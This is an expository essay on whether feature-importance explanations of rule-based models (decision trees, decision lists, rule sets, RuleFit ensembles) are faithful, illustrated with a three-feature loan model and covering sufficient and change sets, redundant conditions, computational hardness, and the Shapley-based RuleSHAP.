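# Faithfulness of Feature Importance in Explanations of Rule-Based Predictions

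## Rules, local explanations and the meaning of faithfulness

A rule-based model makes decisions using if-then rules, such as "if the applicant's debts are high and the income is low, refuse the loan". Human experts write some of these rules, and learning algorithms extract others from records of past cases. Such models are common where someone is accountable for the decision. In *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, Sirocchi and Verda (2025) give the example of clinical decision support, where rule-based systems help staff apply guidelines and treatment protocols, and note that a single model often has hundreds of rules.

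A person affected by a decision seldom wants to read hundreds of rules. They want to know what mattered in their case, and the usual answer is a short list of features with a number or rank for each, called feature importances. These importances are faithful to the extent that they match what the model does. Although anyone can read the rules of a rule-based model, its feature importances are not automatically faithful, even when it has only two rules.

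### From conditions to a decision

The smallest piece of a rule is a condition, which logicians call a literal. It tests one feature, such as "income under 30,000". A rule joins conditions with "and" and attaches an output to them. It fires when all its conditions hold for a case. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) gives an example with three conditions: the person is at least 18 and under 34, is single or living unmarried with a partner, and rents. When that rule fires, the odds that the person frequents bars and night clubs go up.

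A small loan model will serve as the running example. It has three yes/no features:

- A: the debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income) is over 40%
- B: the applicant missed a payment last year
- C: income is under 30,000

Rule 1 declines an applicant if A and C hold. Rule 2 declines an applicant if A and B hold and C does not. The default rule has no conditions and approves an applicant whenever no other rule fires. The model therefore declines exactly when A and (B or C) holds. Three people apply, and the model declines all of them.

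| Applicant | A: high debt ratio | B: missed payment | C: low income | Rule that fires | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | Rule 1 | decline |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | Rule 1 | decline |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | Rule 2 | decline |

The same policy can take several forms, which differ in what happens when more than one rule fires. A decision tree runs one test at a time, and each result leads either to another test or to a decision. Every path from the top of the tree to a decision is a rule, and a case follows exactly one path, so exactly one rule fires. As a tree, the loan model would test the debt ratio first, then income if the ratio is high, then missed payments if income is not low. Reading the rules off the paths gives Rule 1 and Rule 2 word for word. Rule 2 includes "not C" because the path to its decision runs through the income test.

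*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) defines a decision list as a sequence of rules in which the first rule that applies decides the outcome. In such a list, Rule 2 could drop its "not C" because Rule 1 already decides every case with high debt and low income, so the order of the rules enforces the condition.

An unordered rule set (or decision set) does not try its rules in sequence. Ordyniak and colleagues define it so that the rules cannot conflict, since all of them lead to one output and the default rule leads to the other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) allows rules with different outputs, so two rules that disagree may fire on the same case, and the model then needs a way to choose between them. In the sets that the toolkit Orange learned, about 50% of the pairs of rules with different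 outputs could fire together. The figure was 99% for Boomer, a toolkit that deliberately builds overlapping rules because they lead to accurate predictions. The loan model does not have this problem, since Rule 1 requires C and Rule 2 requires its opposite.

Weighted rule ensembles let every fired rule have a share in the result. Friedman and Popescu write the prediction as

F(x) = a₀ + a₁r₁(x) + a₂r₂(x) + …

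where r₁(x) is 1 if the first rule fires on case x and 0 if it doesn't, a₁ is that rule's weight, and a₀ is a constant. They take their rules from trees, one for each point in the tree below the top, so a tree with t endpoints yields 2(t − 1) rules. The loan tree has four endpoints and would yield six. A fitting step then chooses the weights and often sets many of them to zero. To get the loan model back, give Rules 1 and 2 a weight of 1 each, set everything else to zero, and decline when the sum reaches 1. Other ensembles simply vote: in a random forest each tree fires one of its own rules, and the trees' outputs are then combined, in the simplest version by majority.

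### Explaining one decision

A local explanation is about one prediction, whereas a global one is about the whole model. Sirocchi and Verda's importance scores are global because they add up what a feature contributes across a whole rule set. They help a clinic decide what to record about its patients but don't tell one patient why the model flagged her. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe local feature importance, also called attribution, as distributing the credit or blame for a single prediction among the input features.

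An obvious shortcut for explaining a rule-based model's prediction is to quote the rule that fired. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) remark in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that a rule set can serve as a global model, while the rule that fires for a particular example serves as a local explanation of it. For applicant 3, Rule 2 fired, and one of its conditions is that income is *not* under 30,000. Read literally, this means the applicant was refused the loan partly for earning at least 30,000, but if the income were under 30,000, Rule 1 would fire instead and the applicant would still be refused.

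Siala and colleagues call a condition like this one globally redundant because, if it is deleted from its rule, other rules with the same output already cover every case the shortened rule newly catches. Each of the 175 scikit-learn classification trees they could analyse within an hour had at least one such condition, and on average about a third of a tree's conditions were globally redundant. Trees from a second tool, which searches for the best possible tree, had fewer. The shortcut does work if no rules with different outputs overlap and no condition is redundant. The features in the fired rule then form a smallest set whose values guarantee the prediction (their proof covers conditions that fix a feature to a single value). Learned models often fail to meet one or the other of these requirements.

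### Faithful, convincing, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Much later work relies on this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so will be wrong somewhere.

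"True reasoning process" leaves room for argument, and applicant 3 shows how much. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models with the same decisions reason in the same way, so that a method which explains them differently must be unfaithful. Strike "not C" from Rule 2 and no decision changes, yet the quoted rule for applicant 3 no longer mentions income. On that assumption, quoting the fired rule is not a faithful method. Somebody who cares about the steps the program ran could object that the tree really did test the applicant's income. The behavioural reading seems the more useful of the two to an applicant, who wants to know whether the income made any difference, and it is also the one that outsiders can test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight published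 criteria in a common form, and all eight rest on the model's scores for the original input, for altered versions of it, or for both. (Which alterations, and how to score them, is where the criteria part ways.)

People easily mistake plausibility for faithfulness because plausibility is what they can see. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the attached explanation convincing, and takes it for the model's reasoning. The judge's rating of the explanation would not establish its faithfulness, since anyone who could assess that would already understand the model. Better decisions with explanations would not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking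 explanations, and their decisions would improve even though every explanation was false. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats usefulness as distinct from both plausibility and faithfulness.

Fürnkranz and colleagues studied what makes rules convincing by showing people pairs of learned rules, one shorter and one longer, and asking which was more plausible. The rules concerned mushrooms, films, traffic accidents and the quality of life in cities. The whole series of experiments collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 participants. Shorter rules had no advantage, and in two of the four domains people leaned towards the longer ones. Participants did not have to check whether the rules were true, so the study measured only persuasion. It suggests that a superfluous condition like the one in Rule 2 need not make a rule less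 convincing, and might even make it more convincing to some readers.

Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. Suppose applicant 2 would have repaid in full. The refusal was then a mistake, but "high debt ratio and low income" is still a faithful account of how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human-provided correct answers, because those reflect what the model ought to have done.

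Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't show how the phenomenon itself works. Accuracy compares predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so neither identifies what causes the outcomes. They are writing about opaque models in science, but I see no reason rules would be exempt. The loan model may predict defaults well from missed payments even if job loss causes both. The same caution applies to changing an input. We can set C to "no" in the model and leave A alone, but in life a raise would also lower the debt ratio, and the applicant might get the loan for that reason.

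### How important was income?

Even with the model's behaviour as the standard, the question of how much income counted for each of the three applicants can mean at least three different things.

Changing income alone changes the decision for applicant 2, because with a higher income and no missed payment, neither rule fires and the default rule approves the loan. It doesn't change the decision for applicant 3, or for applicant 1, whose missed payment then triggers Rule 2. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) calls a feature a but-for cause if changing it alone changes the decision, and uses this test as its measure of necessity.

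The second question is whether income helps guarantee the decision. For applicant 1, the answer changes to yes. If the high debt ratio and low income are held fixed, the model declines the application whatever the payment record, although low income alone doesn't guarantee this. Income also helps guarantee the decision for applicant 2. For applicant 3, the debt ratio and the missed payment together guarantee the decision, and income plays no part. Sufficient sets and change sets, which come next, make these first two questions exact.

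One way to measure the importance of income is to average its effect on the decision over many situations. Low income changes the decision only for people with high debts and no missed payment, so on average it pushes towards refusal. Applicant 1's income therefore gets a positive amount, even though changing it would not have changed the decision. An income above 30,000 protects some people from refusal, so an average may credit Applicant 3's income with pushing towards approval, although the decision for this applicant did not depend on it. The average also depends on which situations are included. Sarpong and Commey stress that every attribution method depends on assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent and what the case is compared with, and that different choices give different numbers.

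An answer to the third question is therefore a poor guide to the first. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution (2022)* proves this for a broad class of methods, in which the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of the scores for each model. With these methods, a feature can have a positive score even when raising it does not raise the output, and a score of zero even when the output depends on it.

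The gap also appears in real data. On income and credit datasets, Mothilal and Tan found that the features ranked highest by two popular scoring methods, LIME and SHAP, were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. On two of the three datasets, it was easier to flip the decision by altering features outside the top three than by altering those in it. This is partly to be expected, since more features lie outside the top three than in it, but a reader of the ranking would be unlikely to guess it. *Necessary or Sufficient? (2026)* reports something similar for language models that cite three features as grounds for an answer. When the three were ranked by necessity and then by sufficiency, the average correlation between the two rankings was between 0.18 and 0.35, depending on the model, in a task about recommending advisors, and between 0.38 and 0.87 in one about monitoring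 prompts (1 would mean identical rankings).

A single number per feature also hides how the feature acts. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, classifies features by comparing their effect alone with their effect when combined with the others. If all combinations of the loan features are equally common, income gets a different label for each applicant. For applicant 2 it is "amplified", because low income does far more harm when the debt ratio is also high. For applicant 1 it is "redundant", because the other features already produce the refusal. For applicant 3 it is "gated", because a decent income would normally offer some protection, but the missed payment and high debt together remove it. On eight real datasets, 45–57% of the feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP scores had different labels.

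Feature importance is still meaningful, but a faithful explanation has to state which question it answers. Shanklin and colleagues argue that one can check an explanation's accuracy only against a definite claim, and a bare list of features can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they suffice for it. For applicant 1, "Your income counted" is true if it means that high debt and low income together were enough for a refusal, but false if it means that a higher income would have led to approval.

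## Finding what a rule-based prediction depends on

Both meanings of "your income counted" have exact definitions in logic, and anyone who has the rules can compute whether income counted in each sense instead of estimating it. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) surveys this work and sets out its basic definitions.

### Sufficient sets and change sets

Write κ(x) for the model's decision on a case x. The case to explain is v, its decision is c, and vᵢ is its value for feature i. A set X of features guarantees the decision if

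for every possible case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A sufficient set is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, but no longer do so if any feature is removed. Much of the literature calls it an abductive explanation (AXp) or a sufficient reason. Applicant 2 has a high debt ratio, a low income and no missed payment. The set {A, C} is a sufficient set for the refusal because Rule 1 fires with those two values fixed, whatever the payment record, and neither value is enough alone. {A, B, C} also guarantees the refusal, but it is not a sufficient set because B can be removed.

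A set Y of features can change the decision if

for some possible case x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A change set, usually called a contrastive explanation (CXp) in the literature, is a set of features whose values can be changed to change the decision, where no smaller set inside it is enough. Applicant 2 has two change sets, {A} and {C}, because a lower debt ratio alone or a higher income alone would lead to approval.

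Under both definitions, no feature can be removed from a set without disqualifying it, but the set need not have the fewest features possible. One case can therefore have several sufficient sets, either of different sizes or, like applicant 1's, of the same size. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) sorts features by how many of these sets they belong to, since there can be more than one. A necessary feature belongs to every sufficient set, a relevant feature to at least one, and an irrelevant feature to none.

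| Applicant | Sufficient sets | Change sets | Necessary | Relevant, not necessary | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A, B}, {A, C} | {A}, {B, C} | A | B, C | none |
| 2 | {A, C} | {A}, {C} | A, C | none | B |
| 3 | {A, B} | {A}, {B} | A, B | none | C |

Low income is thus necessary for applicant 2's refusal, relevant without being necessary for applicant 1's, and irrelevant to applicant 3's.

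### Freeing one feature at a time

To find a sufficient set, start with every feature fixed at the applicant's value. Free one feature, so that it may take any value, and ask whether the decision can now change. If it can, fix the feature again and keep it. If it can't, leave the feature free for good and go on to the next. After one pass, the features that are still fixed form a sufficient set. For applicant 1, taking the features in alphabetical order:

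| Step | Still fixed | Can the decision change? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free A | B, C | yes, if A is "no" | keep A |
| Free B | A, C | no, Rule 1 fires either way | drop B |
| Free C | A | yes, if B and C are both "no" | keep C |

The result is {A, C}. Trying C before B gives {A, B} instead. Both answers are correct, but a bank that ran the procedure once would tell applicant 1 about only the income or only the missed payment.

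One pass through the features is enough because letting more features vary can only make it easier to change the decision. If A had to stay fixed when B and C were fixed, it still has to stay fixed once B can vary. A model with n features therefore needs only n checks. Each check can take a lot of computation, though, because k free yes/no features have 2ᵏ combinations, any of which might lead to a different decision.

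The same procedure run backwards finds a change set. It starts with every feature free and fixes them one by one, keeping each one fixed only if the decision can still change. For applicant 1, A can be fixed because the decision still changes if B and C both turn to "no". Fixing B as well would prevent any change, so B stays free, and so does C for the same reason. The change set is {B, C}. Fixing B and C first gives {A} instead.

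Sufficient sets and change sets determine each other. Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every change set. Otherwise, altering only the features in the change set would reverse the decision while the sufficient set kept the values that guarantee it. Conversely, a set that shares a feature with every change set guarantees the decision, because keeping its values fixed blocks every way of reversing it. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the smallest sets that share a feature with every change set, and the same holds with the two swapped. Marques-Silva credits the idea to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems, where the corresponding task is to find which components could account for a fault.

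Applicant 1's change sets are {A} and {B, C}. A sufficient set must include a feature from each, so it needs A and either B or C, which gives {A, B} and {A, C}. The duality also implies that a feature belongs to some sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some change set, so "relevant" means the same under either definition. A necessary feature is in every sufficient set, so it forms a change set by itself, and changing it alone can reverse the decision.

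A program can use the duality to list every change set and every sufficient set. Marques-Silva describes a method that repeatedly picks which features to fix and which to free, then checks whether the decision can change. If it can, the program shrinks the free features to a change set and never frees that whole set again. If it can't, the program shrinks the fixed features to a sufficient set and never fixes that whole set again. For applicant 1, freeing everything might lead first to the change set {A}, so A must stay fixed from then on. Fixing A alone leads to the change set {B, C}, so B or C must also stay fixed. Fixing A and B yields the sufficient set {A, B}, and fixing A and C yields {A, C}. No permitted choice is left, so the list is complete.

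### When the fired rule is the wrong explanation

Quoting the fired rule can fail because the rule includes an idle condition, as applicant 3's does with "not C", or because it leaves out a feature that matters. Applicant 1's rule has no idle condition, since A and C form a sufficient set, but it leaves out the missed payment. The missed payment matters exactly as much as the low income, because each completes one of the two sufficient sets and together they form a change set.

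Income appears in applicant 1's rule only because the tree tests income before payments. If the tree tested payments before income, it would still make the same decision for everybody, but applicant 1's rule would become "high debt ratio and missed payment". Applicant 3's rule would lose its idle condition, and applicant 2's rule would gain one, "no missed payment".

Siala and colleagues prove that a condition can be redundant in only two ways. A condition is locally redundant if it follows from the other conditions in its rule, given what is known about possible inputs. In one of their examples, a rule requires both a salary and an age over 10, but only people aged 18 or more have salaries, so the age condition is unnecessary. The other kind, global redundancy, can be found by reversing the condition and looking for a case that satisfies the altered rule but no other rule with the same output.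 If no such case exists, the condition is redundant. "Not C" in Rule 2 is globally redundant because reversing it gives "A, B and C", and Rule 1 already refuses all such applicants.

Without "not C", the loan model's two refusal rules are "A and C" and "A and B", which match applicant 1's two sufficient sets. Removing redundant conditions doesn't always reveal every sufficient set. A different bank might refuse people who have a high debt ratio and a low income, and also people who missed a payment and do *not* have a high debt ratio. Neither rule has a redundant condition. Only the first rule applies to someone in applicant 1's position, but their missed payment and low income are also enough to guarantee a refusal, because one of the two rules will apply whatever their debt ratio. {B, C} is therefore a sufficient set that neither rule contains.

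The problem is worse when rules with different outputs can fire together. Suppose the original bank adds a rule that approves anyone without a missed payment, and approvals take priority when rules conflict. The bank still refuses applicant 1, and Rule 1 is still the only rule that fires. But high debt and low income no longer guarantee a refusal, because an applicant with both and no missed payments now gets the loan. The only sufficient set is {A, B}. Rule 1 therefore contains an irrelevant feature and omits a necessary one, even though no rules conflict in applicant 1's case. If the bank had no policy for resolving conflicts, some cases would have no definite decision, and neither kind of set would be well defined.

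In an ordered list, a decision can depend partly on earlier rules not firing. Marques-Silva adapts a list for recognising dolphins: an animal with gills is not a dolphin; otherwise, an animal with many teeth is; otherwise, an animal of length 4 is not; any other animal is. An animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and length 5 reaches the last line, which has no conditions. Its one sufficient set is {gills, length}, and both features come from rules that did not fire.

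The rule that fires in a decision list may not give the shortest explanation of the prediction. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives an example list that answers "no" if features 1 and 2 both equal 1, otherwise "yes" if feature 3 differs from 1, and otherwise "no". When all three features equal 1, the first rule fires, so {1, 2} is a sufficient set. But {3} is also sufficient, because the only rule that answers "yes" cannot fire while feature 3 equals 1.

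A prediction does not always depend on earlier rules failing to apply. In a list version of the loan model, the first rule does not apply to applicant 3 because income is not low. But that rule also predicts refusal, so the prediction would have been the same if it had applied.

Siala and colleagues proved that the shortcut is safe in a rule set with no conflicts and no redundant conditions. If the fired rule merely has no conflicts with other rules, its features still guarantee the decision, but some may be superfluous. The proof doesn't cover thresholds, which are harder to handle. Suppose one rule refuses anyone who earns under 30,000 and has missed a payment, and another refuses anyone who earns under 20,000. Neither rule has a redundant condition. For a person who earns 15,000 and has missed a payment, both rules fire, and the longer one makes it look as if the missed payment contributed,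 although the income alone is enough for refusal.

### How often learned rules fail the test

Siala and colleagues trained 736 models, mostly on public datasets from the UCI repository, and allowed an hour to analyze each one. Besides Orange and Boomer, they used two toolkits that learn decision trees. Scikit-learn builds trees greedily, one test at a time, while Interpretable AI's software searches for optimal trees. The analysis finished within the hour for 679 of the models.

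| Models | Analysed in time | With a locally redundant condition | With a globally redundant condition | Pairs of rules with different outputs that can fire together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, classification trees | 175 of 196 | 123 | 175 | none |
| scikit-learn, regression trees | 20 of 28 | 20 | 0 | none |
| Interpretable AI, classification trees | 177 of 177 | 82 | 135 | none |
| Interpretable AI, regression trees | 28 of 28 | 25 | 2 | none |
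| Orange, rule sets | 115 of 127 | 1 | 13 | about 50% |
| Boomer, rule ensembles | 164 of 180 | 6 | 20 | 99% |

At least 355 of the 400 trees had some kind of redundant condition, compared with at most 40 of the 279 rule sets and ensembles. A tree's paths are mutually exclusive, which prevents conflicts but adds conditions like "not C". Rule sets don't need those conditions, but their rules can conflict. The fired rule is therefore an unreliable explanation in both kinds of model, because it can include unnecessary conditions in a tree and omit necessary ones in a rule set.

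Not every number in the table is equally bad news. The constraints in this experiment related only conditions on the same feature, for instance that a length over 30 is also a length over 20. A locally redundant condition was therefore always a second test of a feature that the rule tested anyway, and deleting it would not shorten the list of features given to an applicant. Global redundancy is the kind that can put an irrelevant feature on the list. It hardly occurred in regression trees, where two paths seldom predict exactly the same number. In the Interpretable AI classification trees that had it, it affected 10% of conditions on average, against about a third with scikit-learn. As for the conflicts, the test asks whether a pair of rules *could* fire on the same input, not how often a real case triggers both. The figure of 50% for Orange may therefore overstate how many actual decisions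 a conflict affects. (The same test also found conflicts among the rules that Anchors, an explanation method for black-box models, produced for different cases.)

### Paths that are longer than they need to be

Better training would not remove the redundancy from trees. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) proves this with a simple function, which groups an even number of yes/no features into pairs and returns "yes" if both features in at least one pair are "yes". Suppose every pair is "yes, no" except the last, which is "yes, yes". The tree in the paper reaches the last pair only after testing all the others, so the path tests every feature, even though the last two form a sufficient set. With 100 features, the path would have 100 conditions and the sufficient set would have two. Even so, removing any node from the tree would change some decision.

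Learned trees also contain redundant paths. In some of the trees that Izza and colleagues trained for the 2020 paper, these paths covered as much as 98% of all possible inputs. Their later paper, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022), reports redundant paths in trees from textbooks and survey papers, and in trees that other researchers had optimised to be as small as possible. One textbook tree predicts whether somebody will read an online post. For a short follow-up post by a known author, the path tests length, thread and author, although length and author alone determine the prediction.

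One of the optimised trees classifies positions in noughts and crosses by testing whether there is an X in the centre and in each of the four corners. In Marques-Silva's example, only the two right-hand corners hold an X, and the path tests all five squares. The two right-hand corners are the only sufficient set, so the other three features on the path are redundant. Each of these corners is also a change set by itself.

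Superfluous conditions can make an explanation misleading as well as tedious. Marques-Silva discusses a published tree for diagnosing meningococcal meningitis without invasive tests. One path to a positive diagnosis includes tests for symptoms, so a doctor who read it would probably find nothing odd. But the sufficient set for that path contains only being over five and living in a rural area, so the tree diagnoses meningitis in any patient who meets those two conditions, even one with none of the symptoms it tests for.

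### Cheap for trees, hard for lists

Finding all the change sets for a tree takes little work. For each path that leads to a different decision, we list the features on which the case disagrees with the path. We then remove any list that contains another list, and the remaining lists are all the change sets. The loan tree has two paths to approval: "A is no", and "A is yes, C is no, B is no".

| Applicant | Disagrees with "A is no" on | Disagrees with "A is yes, C is no, B is no" on |
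|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C |
| 2 | A | C |
| 3 | A | B |

These are the change sets described earlier, and none of them has to be removed. A tree can't have more change sets than paths, so the computing time stays modest even for a large tree. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one change set, and necessary if it forms a change set alone. The program can also find one sufficient set quickly by picking features until every change set contains at least one of them, then discarding any it doesn't need.

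Finding all the sufficient sets is harder because there can be so many. If there are ten change sets of two features each, and no two share a feature, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to pick one feature from each, and each way gives a sufficient set. Audemard and colleagues prove that the number of sufficient sets can grow exponentially even for shallow trees. They show an image of a handwritten digit whose classification has 482,185,073,664 sufficient sets, some of which share very few features.

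The results for a dataset of loans are closer to the running example. The trees used about 1,100 yes/no features on average, since each threshold on a number counts as a separate feature. A typical (median) decision had about 459 trillion sufficient sets but only 157 change sets. The sufficient sets that the program computed typically had 16 features, while a typical change set had three. About 226 features were relevant and eight were necessary. One sufficient set out of trillions is a true but rather arbitrary answer to "why was I refused?", since it depends on which set the program finds first. The eight necessary features and the short change sets seem a better start.

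Finding a sufficient set with the fewest possible features is NP-hard, even for a tree. No known method keeps the running time manageable on every input as the input grows, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. However, when Audemard and colleagues listed all such sets, the median time was at most a second on 88 of the 90 datasets they tried.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that no fast general method can find even one sufficient set for a decision list unless P = NP, and that unordered rule sets are at least as hard. A simpler problem, deciding whether a given list ever approves anybody, shows where the difficulty comes from. Any puzzle made of constraints can be turned into a decision list that has one rule per constraint, refusing every case that violates it, and a final rule approving all remaining cases. The list approves somebody exactly when the puzzle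 has a solution, so a fast method for the simpler problem would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

A SAT solver is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. These programs have become very good. Each question in the deletion procedure can be written as a formula that keeps the fixed features at their values and requires that some rule with a different output fires while every earlier rule with the original output fails. A solution is an applicant who matches on the fixed features but gets a different decision. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the fixed features guarantee the decision. Somebody who can only run a black-box model on changed inputs may also find such an applicant, but can't prove that none exists without trying every combination.

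Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested this on 360 decision lists learned from 72 datasets. The longest list had 2,055 rules, and the largest formula had almost four million clauses. Running on a laptop with a limit of 30 minutes per list, the program found every sufficient set and every change set for every case in the data. Most cases had only one sufficient set, compared with trillions in the loan trees. This may be partly because the lists treated every feature as a category and didn't split numbers at hundreds of thresholds.

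Deciding whether a feature is relevant can be harder than finding a sufficient set. To show that income is irrelevant, one must show that no sufficient set includes it, and even checking one candidate set may be hard. For random forests and many rule sets, Marques-Silva places the question of relevance in a class of problems believed to be harder than those a SAT solver handles directly. Checking whether a forest used a protected feature such as sex therefore takes more work than finding any one reason behind a decision. For a single tree, the answer is quick to compute because the change sets contain it.

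When sufficient sets are too long to be useful, the guarantee can be relaxed. Marques-Silva describes sets that preserve the decision in at least a chosen share of possible cases, counting all cases equally. In the noughts-and-crosses example, fixing just the top right corner preserves the answer in 14 of the 16 remaining combinations, or 87.5%. Fixing only applicant 1's high debt ratio preserves the refusal in three of four. Such a set is shorter, but it allows exceptions, and how often it preserves the decision in practice depends on how common each combination is.

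### Which applicants are possible?

Every definition so far refers to "possible" cases, and what counts as possible can change the answer. Siala and colleagues write constraints on the possible cases as logical formulas, for example that an unemployed person can't have a salary above 50,000, and add them to each solver query. Without these constraints, a program may wrongly reject a sufficient set because of an applicant who could not exist, or recommend a change that nobody could make.

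Suppose that everyone in the bank's market with a low income also has a high debt ratio. Low income alone then guarantees applicant 2's refusal. Changing only the debt ratio is no longer possible, because nobody in this market has a low income without a high debt ratio. {C} therefore becomes both the only sufficient set and the only change set, and the debt ratio goes from necessary to irrelevant even though the rules are the same. For applicant 1, the sufficient sets become {C} and {A, B}, and the change sets become {A, C} and {B, C}.

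That explanation is better only if the constraint is true. If the bank leaves out a real constraint, its sufficient sets still guarantee the decision, though they may include features that no real case requires. The guarantee fails if the bank adds a false constraint. For example, a single person with a low income and a modest debt ratio would get the loan, although the explanation given to applicant 2 implied that nobody with a low income could.

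## Dividing importance among the conditions of a rule

Sufficient sets and change sets sort an applicant's features into necessary, relevant and irrelevant, but they don't measure how important each one is. The most direct way to measure this in a rule-based model is to calculate how much each rule contributed to the prediction, then divide that amount among the rule's conditions. The division is easy to get wrong. RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu's rule-learning system, includes such a method, and in the loan model it ranks an irrelevant feature joint first.

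### Equal shares

RuleFit measures how much a rule counts in one prediction by the rule's weight times its distance from its average:

Iₖ(x) = |aₖ| · |rₖ(x) − sₖ|

Here rₖ(x) is the rule's output (1 or 0), aₖ is its weight, and sₖ, its support, is the share of training cases on which it fires. The result is how far the prediction would move if we replaced the rule's contribution with its average. We divide this amount equally among the features in the rule, and a feature's importance is the sum of its shares over all the rules that contain it.

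If both loan rules have a weight of 1, and A, B and C are independent and each hold for half of all applicants, then Rule 1 fires on 1/4 of applicants and Rule 2 on 1/8. For applicant 3, Rule 2 fires, so its value of 1 is 7/8 above its average, and A, B and C get 7/24 each. Rule 1 doesn't fire, but its value of 0 is still 1/4 away from its average, so A and C get another 3/24 each.

| Applicant | A: high debt ratio | B: missed payment | C: low income |
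|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/24 | 1/24 | 10/24 |
| 2 | 10/24 | 1/24 | 10/24 |
| 3 | 10/24 | 7/24 | 10/24 |

Applicant 3's income is irrelevant to the refusal, but it gets the same score as the debt ratio and a higher score than the missed payment, which is necessary for the refusal. These two tied conditions, A and C, get equal scores for every possible applicant because both appear in the same two rules. Applicants 1 and 2 get identical scores because the same rule fires for both, although a higher income would have got the loan for applicant 2 but not for applicant 1.

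Friedman and Popescu give a rule importance even when it doesn't fire, because replacing a rule with its opposite, flipping the sign of its weight and adjusting the constant leaves every prediction the same. The opposite rule fires exactly when the original doesn't, so a score that counted only fired rules would depend on which version the model happened to contain.

The effect of the redundant condition in Rule 2 is harder to justify. If the bank removes "not C" from the rule, every applicant still gets the same decision, but applicant 3's scores become 12/24 for A, 9/24 for B and 3/24 for C. Income drops from joint first to last.

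*Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (Fokkema, 2017) describes a version that divides a rule's importance by its number of conditions, not its number of features. In the rule about who frequents bars and night clubs, age would get half the credit instead of a third if its lower and upper limits counted as two conditions. The package's "local" importances are also for groups of cases, and they depend on how much each rule's output varies within the group, so a rule that fires for every member gets zero importance. If applicants 1 and 2 formed a group, every feature would score zero, even though both were refused under Rule 1.

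### Two models that break the equal split

Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, give a counterexample that doesn't need a redundant condition. RuleFit can include a feature directly in the sum, alongside the rules, and both of their models do this with x₁:

F = x₁ + [x₁ < −1] + [x₂ < 3 and x₃ ≥ 0]

G = x₁ + [x₃ ≥ 0]

Each bracket is 1 if the conditions inside it hold and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

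Since x₂ is below 3 in about 99.9% of cases, the last rule in F almost always agrees with the rule in G. RuleFit still gives x₂ half of that rule's importance, about 0.25, which reduces the importance of x₃ from 0.5 in G to about 0.25 in F.

The other fault is that RuleFit can rate x₁ as more important in the model where it has less effect. When x₁ is −2, it lowers G's prediction by 2, and its importance is 2. In F, the first rule fires and offsets part of this decrease, so the net effect is only about −1.16. But RuleFit adds the sizes of the two effects without their signs, which gives an importance of 2.84. This doesn't happen in every case, since the two effects have the same sign when x₁ is between −1 and 0. Across all cases, however, the combined effect of x₁ has a standard deviation of about 0.81 in F and 1 in G, whereas RuleFit's global scores are 1.37 and 1.

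Keeping the signs would let opposing effects cancel, but Spadaccini and colleagues point out that the equal split would still be unfair. Applicant 3's scores would be 4/24 for A, 7/24 for B and 4/24 for C. The model never refuses anyone without a high debt ratio, yet the debt ratio would get the same score as an irrelevant income.

Dropping the signs also makes it hard to tell whether a feature matters at all. In a Bayesian version of RuleFit, the weights have a range of plausible values and are almost never exactly zero. An importance that can't be negative is then above zero even for a feature that is pure noise.

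### The Shapley value of a single rule

Spadaccini and colleagues instead propose RuleSHAP, which uses Shapley values. All of the applicant's features start as unknown and are revealed one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. Here the expected output is calculated by keeping the revealed features at the applicant's values and drawing the others from the data. This is one of several possible value functions.

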